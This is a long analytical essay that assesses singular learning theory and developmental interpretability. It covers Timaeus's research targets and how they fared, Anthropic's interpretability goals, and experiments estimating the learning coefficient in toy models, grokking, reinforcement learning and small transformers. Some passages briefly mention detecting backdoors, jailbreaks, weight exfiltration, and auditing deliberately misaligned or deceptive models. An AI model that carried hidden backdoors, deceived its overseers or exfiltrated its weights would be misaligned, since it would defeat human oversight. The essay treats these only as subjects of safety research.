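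The planners set aside the six months for what they called sanity checks. They would finish analysing a toy model of superposition and do the same for induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Then they would take a range of networks already known to contain circuits and look for phase transitions in their training. They would sort the weights at each transition by their role in it and compare the results with the circuits in the fully trained networks. By the end they expected to know whether the approach "has legs". The toy model was the least informative check, because they had already verified by hand that the two kinds of transition were related there.

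### From phase transitions to developmental stages

Members of the group launched Timaeus, a non-profit, in October 2023, and it has led the work since. In its first progress report, in February 2024, Timaeus announced that it had validated the basic premises of the research (Timaeus, 2024). Its researchers and their collaborators had found phase transitions in the toy model and detected them with the LLC. They had also found "hidden" transitions in two small transformers, one a language model with 3 million parameters and the other a 50,000-parameter model that solves linear regression problems. They had not yet sorted the weights by role.

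The transitions in the transformers were not necessarily fast in terms of training steps. Timaeus still regarded them as consistent with phase transitions in the Bayesian sense, but it began to call them "developmental stages", a term from developmental biology. It now expected that enough important structure forms in discrete stages to make the approach viable. Timaeus had also written "enough" in its 2023 plan, and it did not give a number either time.

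There is a good case that Timaeus had borrowed the idea of suddenness from physics and discovered through experiments that it didn't need it. The free energy formula gives the sample size at which one solution overtakes another, but it doesn't include training steps, so it can't imply that a network will move quickly between the two. In the earlier worked example, the posterior switches from the simple solution to the complicated one within about 1,000 samples, but gradient descent might need many thousands of small steps to make the same switch if the loss is nearly flat along the way. Timaeus had also found changes that someone looking only for sharp drops in the loss would have missed. *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, its 2024 funding proposal, described stages in which the loss changes only slightly while the LLC falls substantially. The researchers reported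 the mismatch themselves, seven months after publishing the plan.

The case for a retreat starts from the same plan, in which the planners presented suddenness as an advantage because measurable quantities diverge at a phase transition and make it easy to spot. They also described the "too infrequent" outcome as one where a network learns most things gradually and without a discrete marker. A slow change that hardly shows in the loss nearly fits that description. Timaeus can answer that the LLC provides the marker, but most curves estimated over a whole training run will bend somewhere, so a researcher who is free to start a new stage at any bend will usually find stages.

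The change from "phase transition" to "stage" could also rule out one way of failing. Phase transitions are events, and most of training could happen outside them. But if stages are consecutive periods that cover all of training, every structure forms in some stage, and the "too infrequent" outcome is impossible by definition.

In February 2025, Timaeus (2025) reported that small language models pass through distinct developmental stages, and said it had hypothesised this in its original post on developmental interpretability. The hypothesis in that post was about phase transitions. A reader who saw only the later report would think the researchers had predicted stages from the start and then confirmed them.

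The finding about speed seems to be a real discovery, and researchers ought to drop mistaken assumptions. But the revised hypothesis is easier to satisfy than the old one. By Lakatos's standard, that is acceptable if the revision leads to new predictions. An obvious one is that stage boundaries drawn from the LLC alone should coincide with independently measured changes in circuits or behaviour. Timaeus did claim in 2025 that its stages correspond to particular structures in the training data, which experiments can test. However, Timaeus did not rewrite the four failure conditions to fit stages in either report, so anyone who wanted to refute the new version would first have to decide what counts as a boundary and how much has to happen at one.

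Some readers had anticipated the ambiguity. A commenter on Timaeus's founding announcement asked people to say whether "phase transition" meant just an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise, since a claim about mechanisms needs more evidence than a claim about the shape of a curve. A reviewer of the 2023 plan doubted that phase transitions should be central. Singular learning theory might explain why networks generalise whether or not they go through phase transitions, and the reviewer thought such an explanation would be more important. If the theory can do this, all four failure conditions could be met and only developmental interpretability would fail. Timaeus noted in 2025 that researchers can use the theory for interpretability without studying development.

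### What happened to the later targets

Timaeus continued to set targets, which became more concrete as it turned to safety. The table lists the main ones from its two reports and its 2024 funding proposal.

| Target | Set in | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model | February 2024 | End of 2024 | Passed in scale: by February 2025 Timaeus was estimating LLCs for models with billions of parameters |
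| Get some idea of whether automated circuit discovery is feasible | February 2024 | Mid-2024 | No verdict in the February 2025 report; Timaeus expected new techniques later in 2025 |
| Detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off | 2024 | May 2025 | Timaeus did not build the detector |
| Study jailbreaks that use very long prompts | 2024 | Early 2025 | Timaeus did not do the project |
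| Singular psychometrics | February 2025 | April 2025 | Never published |
| Weight exfiltration | February 2025 | April 2025 | No separate outcome reported; a related paper on compression followed in October 2025 |
| Concrete safety improvements for frontier models | February 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 | Missed, to judge from the founders' later account |
| Models with tens of billions of parameters | February 2025 | End of 2025 | Not reported as met; in 2026 the founders still described the work as being at billion-parameter scale |

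Singular psychometrics and weight exfiltration were the two projects with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. In the first, the researchers hoped to use the LLC to tell whether a model does well on a test because it has memorised the answers or can generalise. Jesse Hoogland, the founder of Timaeus, wrote in early 2025 that this project was on track to finish by the end of March. In August 2026 he reported that the team had never published it. Other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas, which made the project less valuable, and some of what remained went into the compression paper. The weight exfiltration project was about theoretical limits on how far anyone can compress a model, which matters because a smaller file is easier to steal.

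Hoogland attributed the unfinished work from the 2024 proposal partly to changing priorities and partly to money. Timaeus had asked for $670,000 and received $80,680, about 12% of it. The shortfall is a fair excuse for the backdoor and jailbreaking projects, but a weaker one for the targets of February 2025, which Timaeus set when it already expected about $2.5 million for the year. Hoogland also reported that someone else had detected backdoors with a closely related technique, and that a proposed study of simplicity bias and deceptive alignment had contributed to *You Are What You Eat* and *Patterning*.

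The most important target for alignment was the promise of safety improvements on frontier models within 6 to 12 months. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Timaeus joined researchers from the UK institute's alignment team in June 2026 to form a larger non-profit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. In its founding post, Resolution acknowledges that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. The founding team includes Hoogland and Murfet, and the twelve months had run out in February, so this amounts to conceding that they missed the target.

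Resolution's founders also expect less of singular learning theory on its own than they did in 2023. It is now one of several research bets, "all of which could fail". It might show when to intervene in training, but they say it can't show what behaviour to aim for, which they hope to learn from other methods. They want to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, but they give no date by which the theory should have produced a particular result. Timaeus began with $145,000, while Resolution has $160 million to spend across all its bets, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

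### The three claims of "Zoom In"

Mechanistic interpretability began with claims about what networks are like. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed three:

1. "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." They correspond to directions in the space of activations.
2. "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits."
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

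Olah and colleagues also claimed that people can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits. They called their claims deliberately speculative and meant them both as descriptions of neural networks and as advice about how to study them. They modelled the claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept that living things consist of cells, but Schwann was badly wrong to think that cells form much as crystals do. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state a strong claim even if it might turn out to be similarly wrong.

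It is hard to say what would refute the three claims in *Zoom In*, although they are clearer than most statements about what goes on inside a network. A reader who recommended the paper on a forum when it appeared praised them as specific, concrete and testable. The first claim, that features are fundamental, allows a feature to be any direction, so polysemantic neurons, which respond to several different things, don't count against it. Olah and colleagues described one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They saw such neurons as a major obstacle, since two connected neurons with five meanings each give 25 connections to sort out, but they hoped to "unfold" the network into pure features. Even if features turned out not to be fundamental, someone could still defend the first claim as good advice. The second claim, that features are connected by weights, is close to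 true by definition unless it means that people can understand the connections, because any set of features in a network will be connected in some way. The third, that similar features form in different models, leaves open how similar they have to be, and in how many models.

They were much more exacting about individual features. To show that certain neurons in an image classifier detect curves, they gave seven kinds of evidence. Images generated to make one of these neurons fire strongly contained curves. Photographs that made it fire contained curves at the expected angle, and it responded as expected to artificial curves. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle took over. They could read a method for detecting curves from the weights leading into the neuron, and later neurons used its output to build circles and other curved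 shapes. Finally, they set the weights by hand to carry out the method they had inferred, and the result closely resembled the original neurons.

Several of these checks could easily have failed. If the handwritten weights had detected nothing, that would have cast doubt on the explanation. So in 2020 the programme already had a demanding standard for the claim that a given neuron detects curves, but none for the much broader claim that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks.

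### Amodei's goal for 2027

Olah later helped found Anthropic, where Amodei set the field's most prominent deadline. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Gülen (2025) covered the announcement that April in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*.

This is hard to score because nobody can tell whether a method finds most of a model's problems without a complete list of them, and no such list exists for a model in actual use. Researchers can get around this by planting problems. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively. Anthropic could have set a target by promising that auditors using interpretability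 would find a stated share of planted flaws, but Amodei gave no such figure and named nobody to judge the outcome. He also didn't say whether he meant the beginning or the end of 2027.

In the same essay, he also said he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, like an MRI scan for models. This seems to differ from the 2027 goal only in how advanced the models are and how thorough the scan is. He may have meant the earlier date as a target and the later one as what he expected.

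*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that people should stop treating interpretability as the one reliable way to detect deception and use it as one imperfect safeguard among several. A sensible target would then be for interpretability to catch problems that the other safeguards miss.

Anthropic adopted a target of roughly this kind in February 2026. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals, included a goal for checking that its Claude models behave as intended. According to *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of former goals, the company would aim to use interpretability to get "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It would also test its methods thoroughly, probably on models it had deliberately made misaligned. The deadline was October 1, 2026. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the interpretability part of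 the goal, compared with high confidence in the rest, and warned that it might not finish applying these techniques to a new model by the model's initial release.

On October 19, Anthropic (2026) reported that evidence from interpretability now appears in all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. It had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It then retired the goal in its current form while it considers which alignment goals work best. The update shows that Anthropic uses interpretability, but it does not show whether interpretability revealed anything that behavioural tests had missed, which was the demanding part of the target.

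The company set a more precise goal elsewhere on the same roadmap. It promised an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It compared the two on 8 questions for each of 3 generations of safeguards, and the internal method did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Interpretability is harder to test than jailbreaking, but a similar comparison between auditors with and without interpretability tools is quite possible.

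The deadline for the 2027 goal hasn't passed, but Anthropic doesn't repeat the goal on its current roadmap or on its interpretability team's web page. On the team's page, Anthropic says the team aims to explain how language models behave and to use that understanding to find problems that are hard to see from the outside. This describes the work well but, unlike the 2027 goal, includes no date or level of reliability.

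### Who decided whether the targets had been met

In both programmes, the people who set the targets also reported on them. Timaeus declared in 2024 that it had validated the basic premises of developmental interpretability, and in 2025 that it had validated singular learning theory as a science of deep learning. It added in 2025 that this did not show that the techniques would work on frontier models or that they would make anyone safer. Conferences accepted some of the papers behind these statements, but their reviewers were judging individual papers and had not been asked whether phase transitions were too infrequent.

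Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR AI, gave the closest thing to an outside judgement in a comment on the 2024 funding proposal. He disclosed that he informally advised Timaeus and that Hoogland worked from FAR AI's offices. He was impressed by how well the team worked but somewhat sceptical of the research, because other elegant theories of neural networks had turned out to explain little. He hadn't had time to evaluate it in depth and asked people not to defer to him on it. If the approach was a dead end, he expected Timaeus to recognise this eventually and move on to something else.

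Timaeus has the longer list of missed targets largely because it made more promises that can be checked. Anyone can confirm that it didn't publish singular psychometrics by April 2025. After 2027, it will be much harder to show that Anthropic can't reliably detect most model problems, because nobody has said how many problems there are.

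## Does the learning coefficient behave as predicted in small models?

The most demanding tests of singular learning theory have been in a few small models where researchers can calculate the learning coefficient λ exactly and sample the Bayesian posterior directly. The theory's predictions about the posterior have mostly been correct. During ordinary training, estimates of λ usually move in the direction the theory suggests, but nobody has yet been able to predict when they will move.

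### How researchers estimate the coefficient

Nobody can directly measure the volumes in the volume law for a network with millions of parameters. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, instead start at a trained parameter setting w*, sample nearby settings, and measure how much the loss rises on average. Around a simple solution, many changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged, so the average rise is small.

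The parameters wander according to the probability distribution

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ · ℓₙ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² ),

where n is the number of training examples and ℓₙ(w) is the average loss on them. With β = 1, the first term would give the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, which weakens the pull of the data and lets the parameters range more widely. Statisticians call the result a *tempered* posterior. The second term *localises* it. It works like a spring attached to w*, and γ is the stiffness of the spring. The estimate is then

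λ̂ = nβ · ( average of ℓₙ(w) − ℓₙ(w*) ).

This works because the quantity of settings with excess loss near ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1) by the volume law, leaving out the logarithm, and the tempered posterior weights those settings by exp(−nβε). Under these two factors together, the average excess loss is exactly λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ recovers λ. For the one-parameter loss u², the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ) and the estimate is 1/2. For u⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4. Both estimates are correct. β is chosen so that the average total loss equals nℓₙ(w*) + λ log n, which is the free energy formula.

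Lau and colleagues sample from this distribution using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, adds the pull of the spring, and adds random noise. Each step takes about as much compute as a training step. The researcher must choose the stiffness γ, the step size, the batch size, the number of steps, and how many early steps to discard.

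These choices can change the answer. Suppose a model has one parameter u and the loss is a·u². The exact λ is 1/2 for any positive a, however small. Even a perfect sampler would return nβa/(2nβa + γ). With 500 examples and γ = 1, that gives:

| Steepness a | Exact λ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.497 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.308 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.008 |

The estimator treats a direction in which the loss rises very slowly as if it were flat. More data would correct this, because the exact λ describes the limit of infinitely many examples, but researchers always work with a finite number. Lau and colleagues proved that their average matches the free energy of the distribution with the spring attached, but they only conjecture that the spring leaves the coefficient unchanged if γ is suitable.

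### Estimates against exact values

A deep linear network is a stack of layers with no nonlinear steps. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but many different stacks multiply out to the same matrix, so the model is singular. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficients of these networks in 2024. Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with that formula in networks of up to 100 million parameters. The estimates closely matched the exact values, even when the researchers used the same data to train the network by gradient descent and to estimate the coefficient. This is a severe test in Mayo's sense, because an estimator that simply returned half the number of parameters would have failed it.

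An independent check agreed less closely with the theory. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden layer of width r. The exact learning coefficient for these networks is 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates was 87.3r − 0.43r², which has the right shape but is 11 to 13% too low over the whole range.

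Lakkapragada also estimated λ for polynomials with up to about a thousand coefficients, on inputs between −1 and 1 or in narrower intervals. A polynomial is a regular model, so λ should be about half the degree. The estimates were lower than that, especially on the narrower intervals. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs makes the model singular because different polynomials might agree on a short interval, but two polynomials that agree on a whole interval are the same polynomial. A likelier cause is the one in the table above. When inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, x¹⁰⁰ is at most about 10⁻³⁰, so its coefficient barely affects the loss. Each data set also had only 500 points, too few to determine a thousand coefficients. The low estimates are therefore evidence against the estimator at realistic sample sizes rather than against the theory.

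The exact learning coefficient is unknown for most networks, so Lau and colleagues could only compare estimates with one another when they studied ResNet18, an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (a setting that carries each training step over into the next) were all associated with lower estimates and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss was zero in most of the runs. Such comparisons are still useful if the estimation errors are similar for every network. Estimates in large language models raise further problems, which are covered with the evidence on transformers.

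### The toy model of superposition

The best test of the free energy formula uses a network small enough that its solutions can be drawn on paper. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a network that compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each input contains a single feature, with a strength between 0 and 1. The network assigns each feature an arrow in the plane and represents the input as a point along its feature's arrow. To reconstruct a feature, it multiplies that point by the feature's arrow, adds an adjustable number called a bias, and turns negative results into zero. Each arrow has two coordinates, so the six arrows and six biases give the network 18 parameters.

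Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are *critical points* of the loss, places where its slope is zero. In the 5-gon, five features have arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon, and the sixth has none. In the 6-gon, all six features have arrows, but neighbouring arrows are only 60 degrees apart and interfere more, which requires longer arrows and more negative biases. The 5⁺-gon is also a pentagon, but its output for the sixth feature is always 1/12, that feature's average value.

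They could also calculate the learning coefficients by hand. Rotating the whole figure doesn't change the loss, so 17 of the 18 directions matter for the 6-gon and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the 5-gon, the ignored feature's arrow and bias can also vary within limits without affecting the loss, so three more directions don't matter and λ = 14/2 = 7.

| Solution | λ | Loss | Prior term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 |
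| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

The 6-gon's loss is lower by 0.02055 per example and its λ is higher by 1.5. If nothing else matters, the two free energies are equal when

0.02055 · n = 1.5 · log n,

which gives n ≈ 445. With fewer examples the posterior should favour the 5-gon, and with more it should favour the 6-gon.

That figure depends on two conditions. One is that the constant terms that the formula leaves out are the same for both solutions, which they aren't. Chen and colleagues used a bell-shaped prior that favours small parameters, and the 6-gon's parameters are larger, so the prior penalises it more. The last column of the table gives the penalty, which is half the sum of the squared parameters. Adding the difference of 2.75 to the right-hand side moves the crossing to 601. Each further unit from such terms moves it by about 55 examples, and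 the researchers acknowledge that nobody understands all of these terms well.

The other condition is that the loss in the table is the negative log likelihood per example, which is the quantity in the free energy formula. Chen and colleagues define their probability model with a factor of one half in front of the squared error, but the losses they tabulate omit it. Following the definition literally means halving the 0.02055, which moves the crossing to much larger sample sizes.

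| | Constant terms dropped | Prior included |
|---|---|---|
| Loss as tabulated | 445 | 601 |
| Loss halved | 1,010 | 1,317 |

Chen and colleagues then sampled the posterior. For each sample size, they generated ten data sets and ran six chains on each, using a standard sampler rather than SGLD. They sorted the results by the number of polygon corners and positive biases. The dominant solution changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples, which agrees well with 601 but not with the other three figures. The most likely explanation for the missing half is that the program left it out too. If the program did include it, the formula was wrong by a factor of about two and the agreement with 601 is a coincidence.

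If 601 is the right figure, the experiment is good evidence that λ matters, because the changeover would come at about 134 examples if both solutions had the same λ and differed only in loss and prior. The theory's predictions also held for another pair of shapes. With five features, the sampled posterior moved from a square to a pentagon, as predicted. It also never settled on the square with a constant guess for the fifth feature, which the theory predicts even though that solution has a lower loss than the plain square.

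However, the test works only for a narrow range of dataset sizes. Below about 400 examples, the samples lie too far from any polygon to classify reliably. At 4,000, the chains got stuck where they started, and most stayed near the 5⁺-gon without finding the better 6-gon. The polygons are also an easy case. For the 5-gon and 6-gon, λ is half the number of directions that affect the loss, and Chen and colleagues point out that older and simpler mathematics gives the same free energy. The experiment supports counting these directions, but it doesn't test the distinctive part of Watanabe's theory, its treatment of minima with corners and crossings.

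### Gradient descent in the same model

Chen and colleagues also trained the network with stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. They started it near a square, a poor solution, so that it would have to pass through better ones. About a quarter of the 30 runs made a visible transition, in which the loss fell suddenly from one plateau to another while the estimated LLC jumped. Another 400 runs, started from posterior samples, showed plateaus at the loss values of the polygons the researchers had classified, and the plateaus with lower loss had higher LLC estimates. The estimator gave negative values at the most degenerate solutions, which is impossible for λ, but the estimates still put the solutions in the right order.

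This is why the researchers proposed the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, which holds that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. The converse need not be true. The change from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the clearest one in the posterior, never appeared in training. Two solutions can be far apart or separated by a region of high loss, and gradient descent has to travel between them, while the posterior can put weight on both solutions at once.

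Of the eight kinds of transition that did appear in training, the free energy calculation supports a Bayesian counterpart for six and is inconclusive for two. But the hypothesis is rather weak, because it allows the counterpart to occur at any sample size. By the same formula, the 5⁺-gon becomes more probable than the 5-gon under the posterior at about 1,600 examples. Gradient descent moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon with only 1,000 examples, at which the 5-gon was still about 30 times as probable. So the hypothesis can be true even if the posterior for the actual training set favours the opposite transition. Whether training follows Bayesian learning more closely than this is a question about rival explanations of generalisation.

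### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. With p = 12 hours, 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers train a small network on some of the p² possible sums and test it on the rest. The network often fits its training sums early, does badly on the others for a long time, and then suddenly gets them right. This late, sudden generalisation is called *grokking*.

Singular learning theory suggests that two solutions compete, one that memorises the training sums and one that adds. Both have almost no training loss, so the loss term in the free energy is nearly the same for each, and the posterior should favour the one with the lower λ. If the adding solution is the simpler one, the LLC should fall when the network groks. In the toy model of superposition, the LLC instead rises at each transition, because the new solution is more complicated but has a lower loss.

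Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob investigated this in a hackathon project in October 2023. According to Lakkapragada, they found that the local learning coefficient (LLC) grew linearly with p in networks that had learned addition modulo p. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Panickssery and Vaintrob also observed that an LLC calculated from training data alone moves with the loss on unseen sums, and it obtains the same result on a larger scale.

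Cullen and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons and p = 53, and averaged over 100 runs. After training accuracy had levelled off, the LLC rose to a peak and then declined, and accuracy on unseen sums climbed steeply during the decline. Because the LLC was estimated without the unseen sums, someone tracking it could have seen a sign of generalisation in the training data that training loss and accuracy would not have shown.

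The trace of the Hessian, an older and simpler measure, did nearly as well as the LLC and would have been enough to notice that a network was about to grok. The trace adds up how sharply the loss curves in every direction. The researchers tracked both measures, which rose and fell together until the network had grokked. The LLC then fell further to a plateau, while the trace increased.

Cullen and colleagues also derived exact formulas, for a network whose neurons square their inputs. Each neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. One direction is redundant, because doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four changes nothing. With K neurons, a typical solution that has learned features therefore has

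λ = ½K(3p − 1).

The final LLC did increase linearly with both K and p in their experiments. This only weakly supports the theory, because the number of parameters, 3pK, also increases linearly with both. For p = 53, the formula and half the parameter count differ by less than 1%.

The formulas also don't predict the drop in the LLC that they were meant to explain. Cullen and colleagues derive a λ of at most ½pK for the memorising solution, which is 27,136 when p = 53 and K = 1,024. The formula for the generalising solution gives 80,896, which is about three times as large when it should be smaller. The two numbers aren't really comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the second layer's weights. Cullen and colleagues also point out that a trained network may use fewer distinct neurons than it has, which would lower the second number. The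 evidence that the LLC falls during grokking therefore comes from measurement, and nobody has yet derived the fall from the theory for this network.

A lower LLC also doesn't always mean a better solution. Lau and colleagues describe a model with a single parameter that can produce either a very simple function or a random lookup table, wired so that the simple function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16. The coefficient measures how easily a particular network can implement a function, and a strange enough network can implement the random table more easily. Lakkapragada found something similar in practice, where a large network that memorised a wave-shaped curve had a lower LLC than a compact model designed to generalise. Comparisons are safer within a single architecture, as in the grokking experiments.

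### Reinforcement learning

Watanabe's free energy formula doesn't directly cover reinforcement learning, where a system's own behaviour produces its data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to this setting. It replaces the loss with the *regret*, which is how much less reward a policy earns on average than the best possible policy. It also reweights each recorded episode by how likely the policy being evaluated is to produce it, so that episodes from earlier policies can still be used. The proof assumes the episodes are independent, though they may come from different policies.

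It needs a further technical condition, which limits how much the regret estimate can vary near the solution. In the setting of their main theorem, this condition holds automatically at the best policies, but researchers would have to verify it at a worse policy where training might pause. This matters because the interesting predictions are about an agent leaving such a policy for a better one.

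Elliott and colleagues predicted that, during ordinary training, regret would fall in sudden steps separated by plateaus and the LLC would rise at each step. Others had already seen stages in reinforcement learning, so only the LLC prediction was new.

The researchers tested it with a simulated mouse that has to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese is always in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. The grid has only 14,520 possible arrangements, so they could calculate the regret exactly. Early in a typical training run, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. Later it heads for the top-left region but passes through the cheese on the way if it can. In the end it goes straight to the cheese. The estimated LLC rose rapidly at the transitions and was higher for later policies.

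The result supports the theory only moderately, because almost anyone who expects agents to learn crude policies before precise ones would also expect a later policy to depend on more of the network. The estimates were also noisy (28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 runs for the first policy), so small differences between runs mean little.

Elliott and colleagues also found that the LLC gradually declined in every run after the mouse had learned to go straight to the cheese, even though the policy and the regret hardly changed. They had not predicted this, but the free energy formula can accommodate it, because the formula favours the simpler of two equally good solutions. The LLC also kept falling after grokking, when accuracy was already at its maximum. In both cases the network's internal organisation apparently became simpler while its behaviour stayed the same, so a large change in the LLC need not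 indicate a change in behaviour.

### Can free energy predict when a network will change?

None of the results so far predicts how long a transition takes. Lakkapragada tried to predict this using an idea from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, under which the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier the molecules must cross. Lakkapragada hypothesized that the time a network needs to move between two solutions depends exponentially on the change in free energy between them.

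The first test used modular addition with p = 53. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the possible sums, and 168 of them grokked. Among those, the logarithm of the waiting time showed a weak downward trend against the change in free energy, which explained only a small part of the variation. Lakkapragada considers the trend consistent with the hypothesis, but the predicted direction is unclear. The paper defines the change as the earlier free energy minus the later one, which is positive if free energy falls, but then describes it as negative. The analysis also leaves out the 332 networks that didn't grok. Some of them might have grokked with longer training, and excluding the slowest networks can distort a trend in waiting times.

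The second test used 60 toy models of superposition, and the trend was upward. To find transitions, Lakkapragada smoothed the loss curve and looked for stretches that accounted for at least a tenth of the total fall in loss. A cruder method without smoothing gave a downward trend in the same kind of experiment. Lakkapragada reported both results and called the test inconclusive, which is right because the direction of the trend depended on how transitions were identified.

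Neither test is much evidence against singular learning theory itself, because the hypothesis is a doubtful addition to it. In chemistry, the waiting time depends on the height of the barrier, not on the difference in energy between the start and the end, so a reaction that releases a great deal of energy can still take years to begin. Lakkapragada lists a way of estimating the barriers between solutions as future work, and without one the hypothesis hasn't been fairly tested. Still, the theory offers no usable forecast of when even networks this small will acquire a new ability.

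### Predictions and outcomes

Researchers published most of these predictions together with the results, so the publication dates seldom show which came first. The exceptions are cases where known mathematics had already determined the answer.

| Prediction | Fixed before the experiment? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates match the exact λ in deep linear networks | Yes, by a theorem | **Confirmed**, up to 100 million parameters |
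| In low-rank linear networks, λ = ½r(200 − r) | Yes, by a standard formula | **Mixed**: right shape, values 11–13% too low |
| For polynomials, λ is about half the degree | Yes, by the theory of regular models | **Failed**: estimates too low, probably the estimator's fault |
| With more data, the posterior moves from the 5-gon to the 6-gon | Yes in general form, by the free energy formula | **Confirmed** |
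| It does so at about 601 examples | Partly: λ and the loss follow from the mathematics, but the constant term appeared with the result | **Mixed**: observed at 600–700, with a factor of one half unexplained |
| Transitions in training have Bayesian counterparts | No: the planners of 2023 had already seen the link in this model | **Mixed**: supported for six of eight, inconclusive for two |
| The LLC falls when a network groks | Not for the 2026 experiment, which followed a similar finding from 2023 | **Confirmed** by measurement, but not derived from the formulas |
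| After grokking, the LLC is linear in p and in the number of neurons | Linear growth with p was known from 2023; the formula appeared with the results | **Confirmed**, though a parameter count predicts the same |
| In reinforcement learning, the LLC rises when regret drops | Derived from the theory, but published with the results | **Confirmed** in one small environment |
| The change in free energy predicts the time to grok | Published with the result | **Mixed**: weak trend in 168 networks |
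| It also predicts the time between transitions in the toy model | Yes, carried over from the grokking test | **Mixed**: inconclusive, and the sign depends on how transitions are detected |

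## Does the learning coefficient mark real stages of learning in transformers?

In small transformers, pauses in the estimated LLC roughly line up with changes in what the network can do. It is much less clear that the estimates measure the learning coefficient, λ. Nobody knows its exact value for a transformer, so researchers have to compare the estimates with other evidence, such as a new ability, the type of an attention head, or the effect of removing a component. In a language model with a billion parameters, the estimates only partly agreed with such evidence, and the usual sampling method moved the weights so far that the network's predictions changed completely.

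### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, studied the two small transformers from Timaeus's first progress report: a 3-million-parameter language model with two layers of attention heads, and a 50,000-parameter regression model. Each regression problem had its own hidden set of coefficients, drawn at random. The researchers showed the regression model a series of inputs with noisy outputs, and it had to predict the next output by inferring the coefficients from those examples, which is called *in-context learning*.

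They estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) at many points in training, smoothed the curve, and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve was nearly flat. They looked for matching changes in the network's structure and behaviour only after setting these boundaries.

| Network | Training steps | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | Predicts the next word from the current word alone |
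| | 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and uses word position |
| | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads begin to attend to the previous word; the LLC falls |
| | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning appears |
| | After 17,000 | None found |
| Regression model | 0–1,000 | Makes the best guess that ignores the examples |
| | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the final layer normalisation go to zero; the LLC falls |
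| | 126,000–320,000 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers; the LLC falls again |
| | After 320,000 | None found |

Eight of the ten stages came with a change the researchers could interpret. The LLC alone set the boundaries between stages, so the researchers could not have moved them to fit the behaviour. But they knew the boundaries when they chose which changes to report, and a network changes in so many ways during training that a long enough search will find an interpretable change in almost any period. The induction heads are the best evidence against this worry, because earlier research had found them in the same kind of network and anyone would have looked for them anyway.

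The timing is also loose, and Hoogland and colleagues write only that the stages "roughly coincided" with the changes. The heads that attend to the previous word develop over both the third and fourth stages. The heads that later form the induction circuit start to work together in the second stage, before this is visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns. A stricter test would choose the behaviours in advance and compare the LLC's boundaries with boundaries placed at random.

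Two further results support the LLC. Training runs with different random seeds gave similar stages. In the regression model, the LLC showed clear boundaries between stages, while statistics of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, did not. The LLC's advantage over a simpler measure was clearer here than in modular addition, where the trace of the Hessian was nearly as good at signalling that a network was about to grok.

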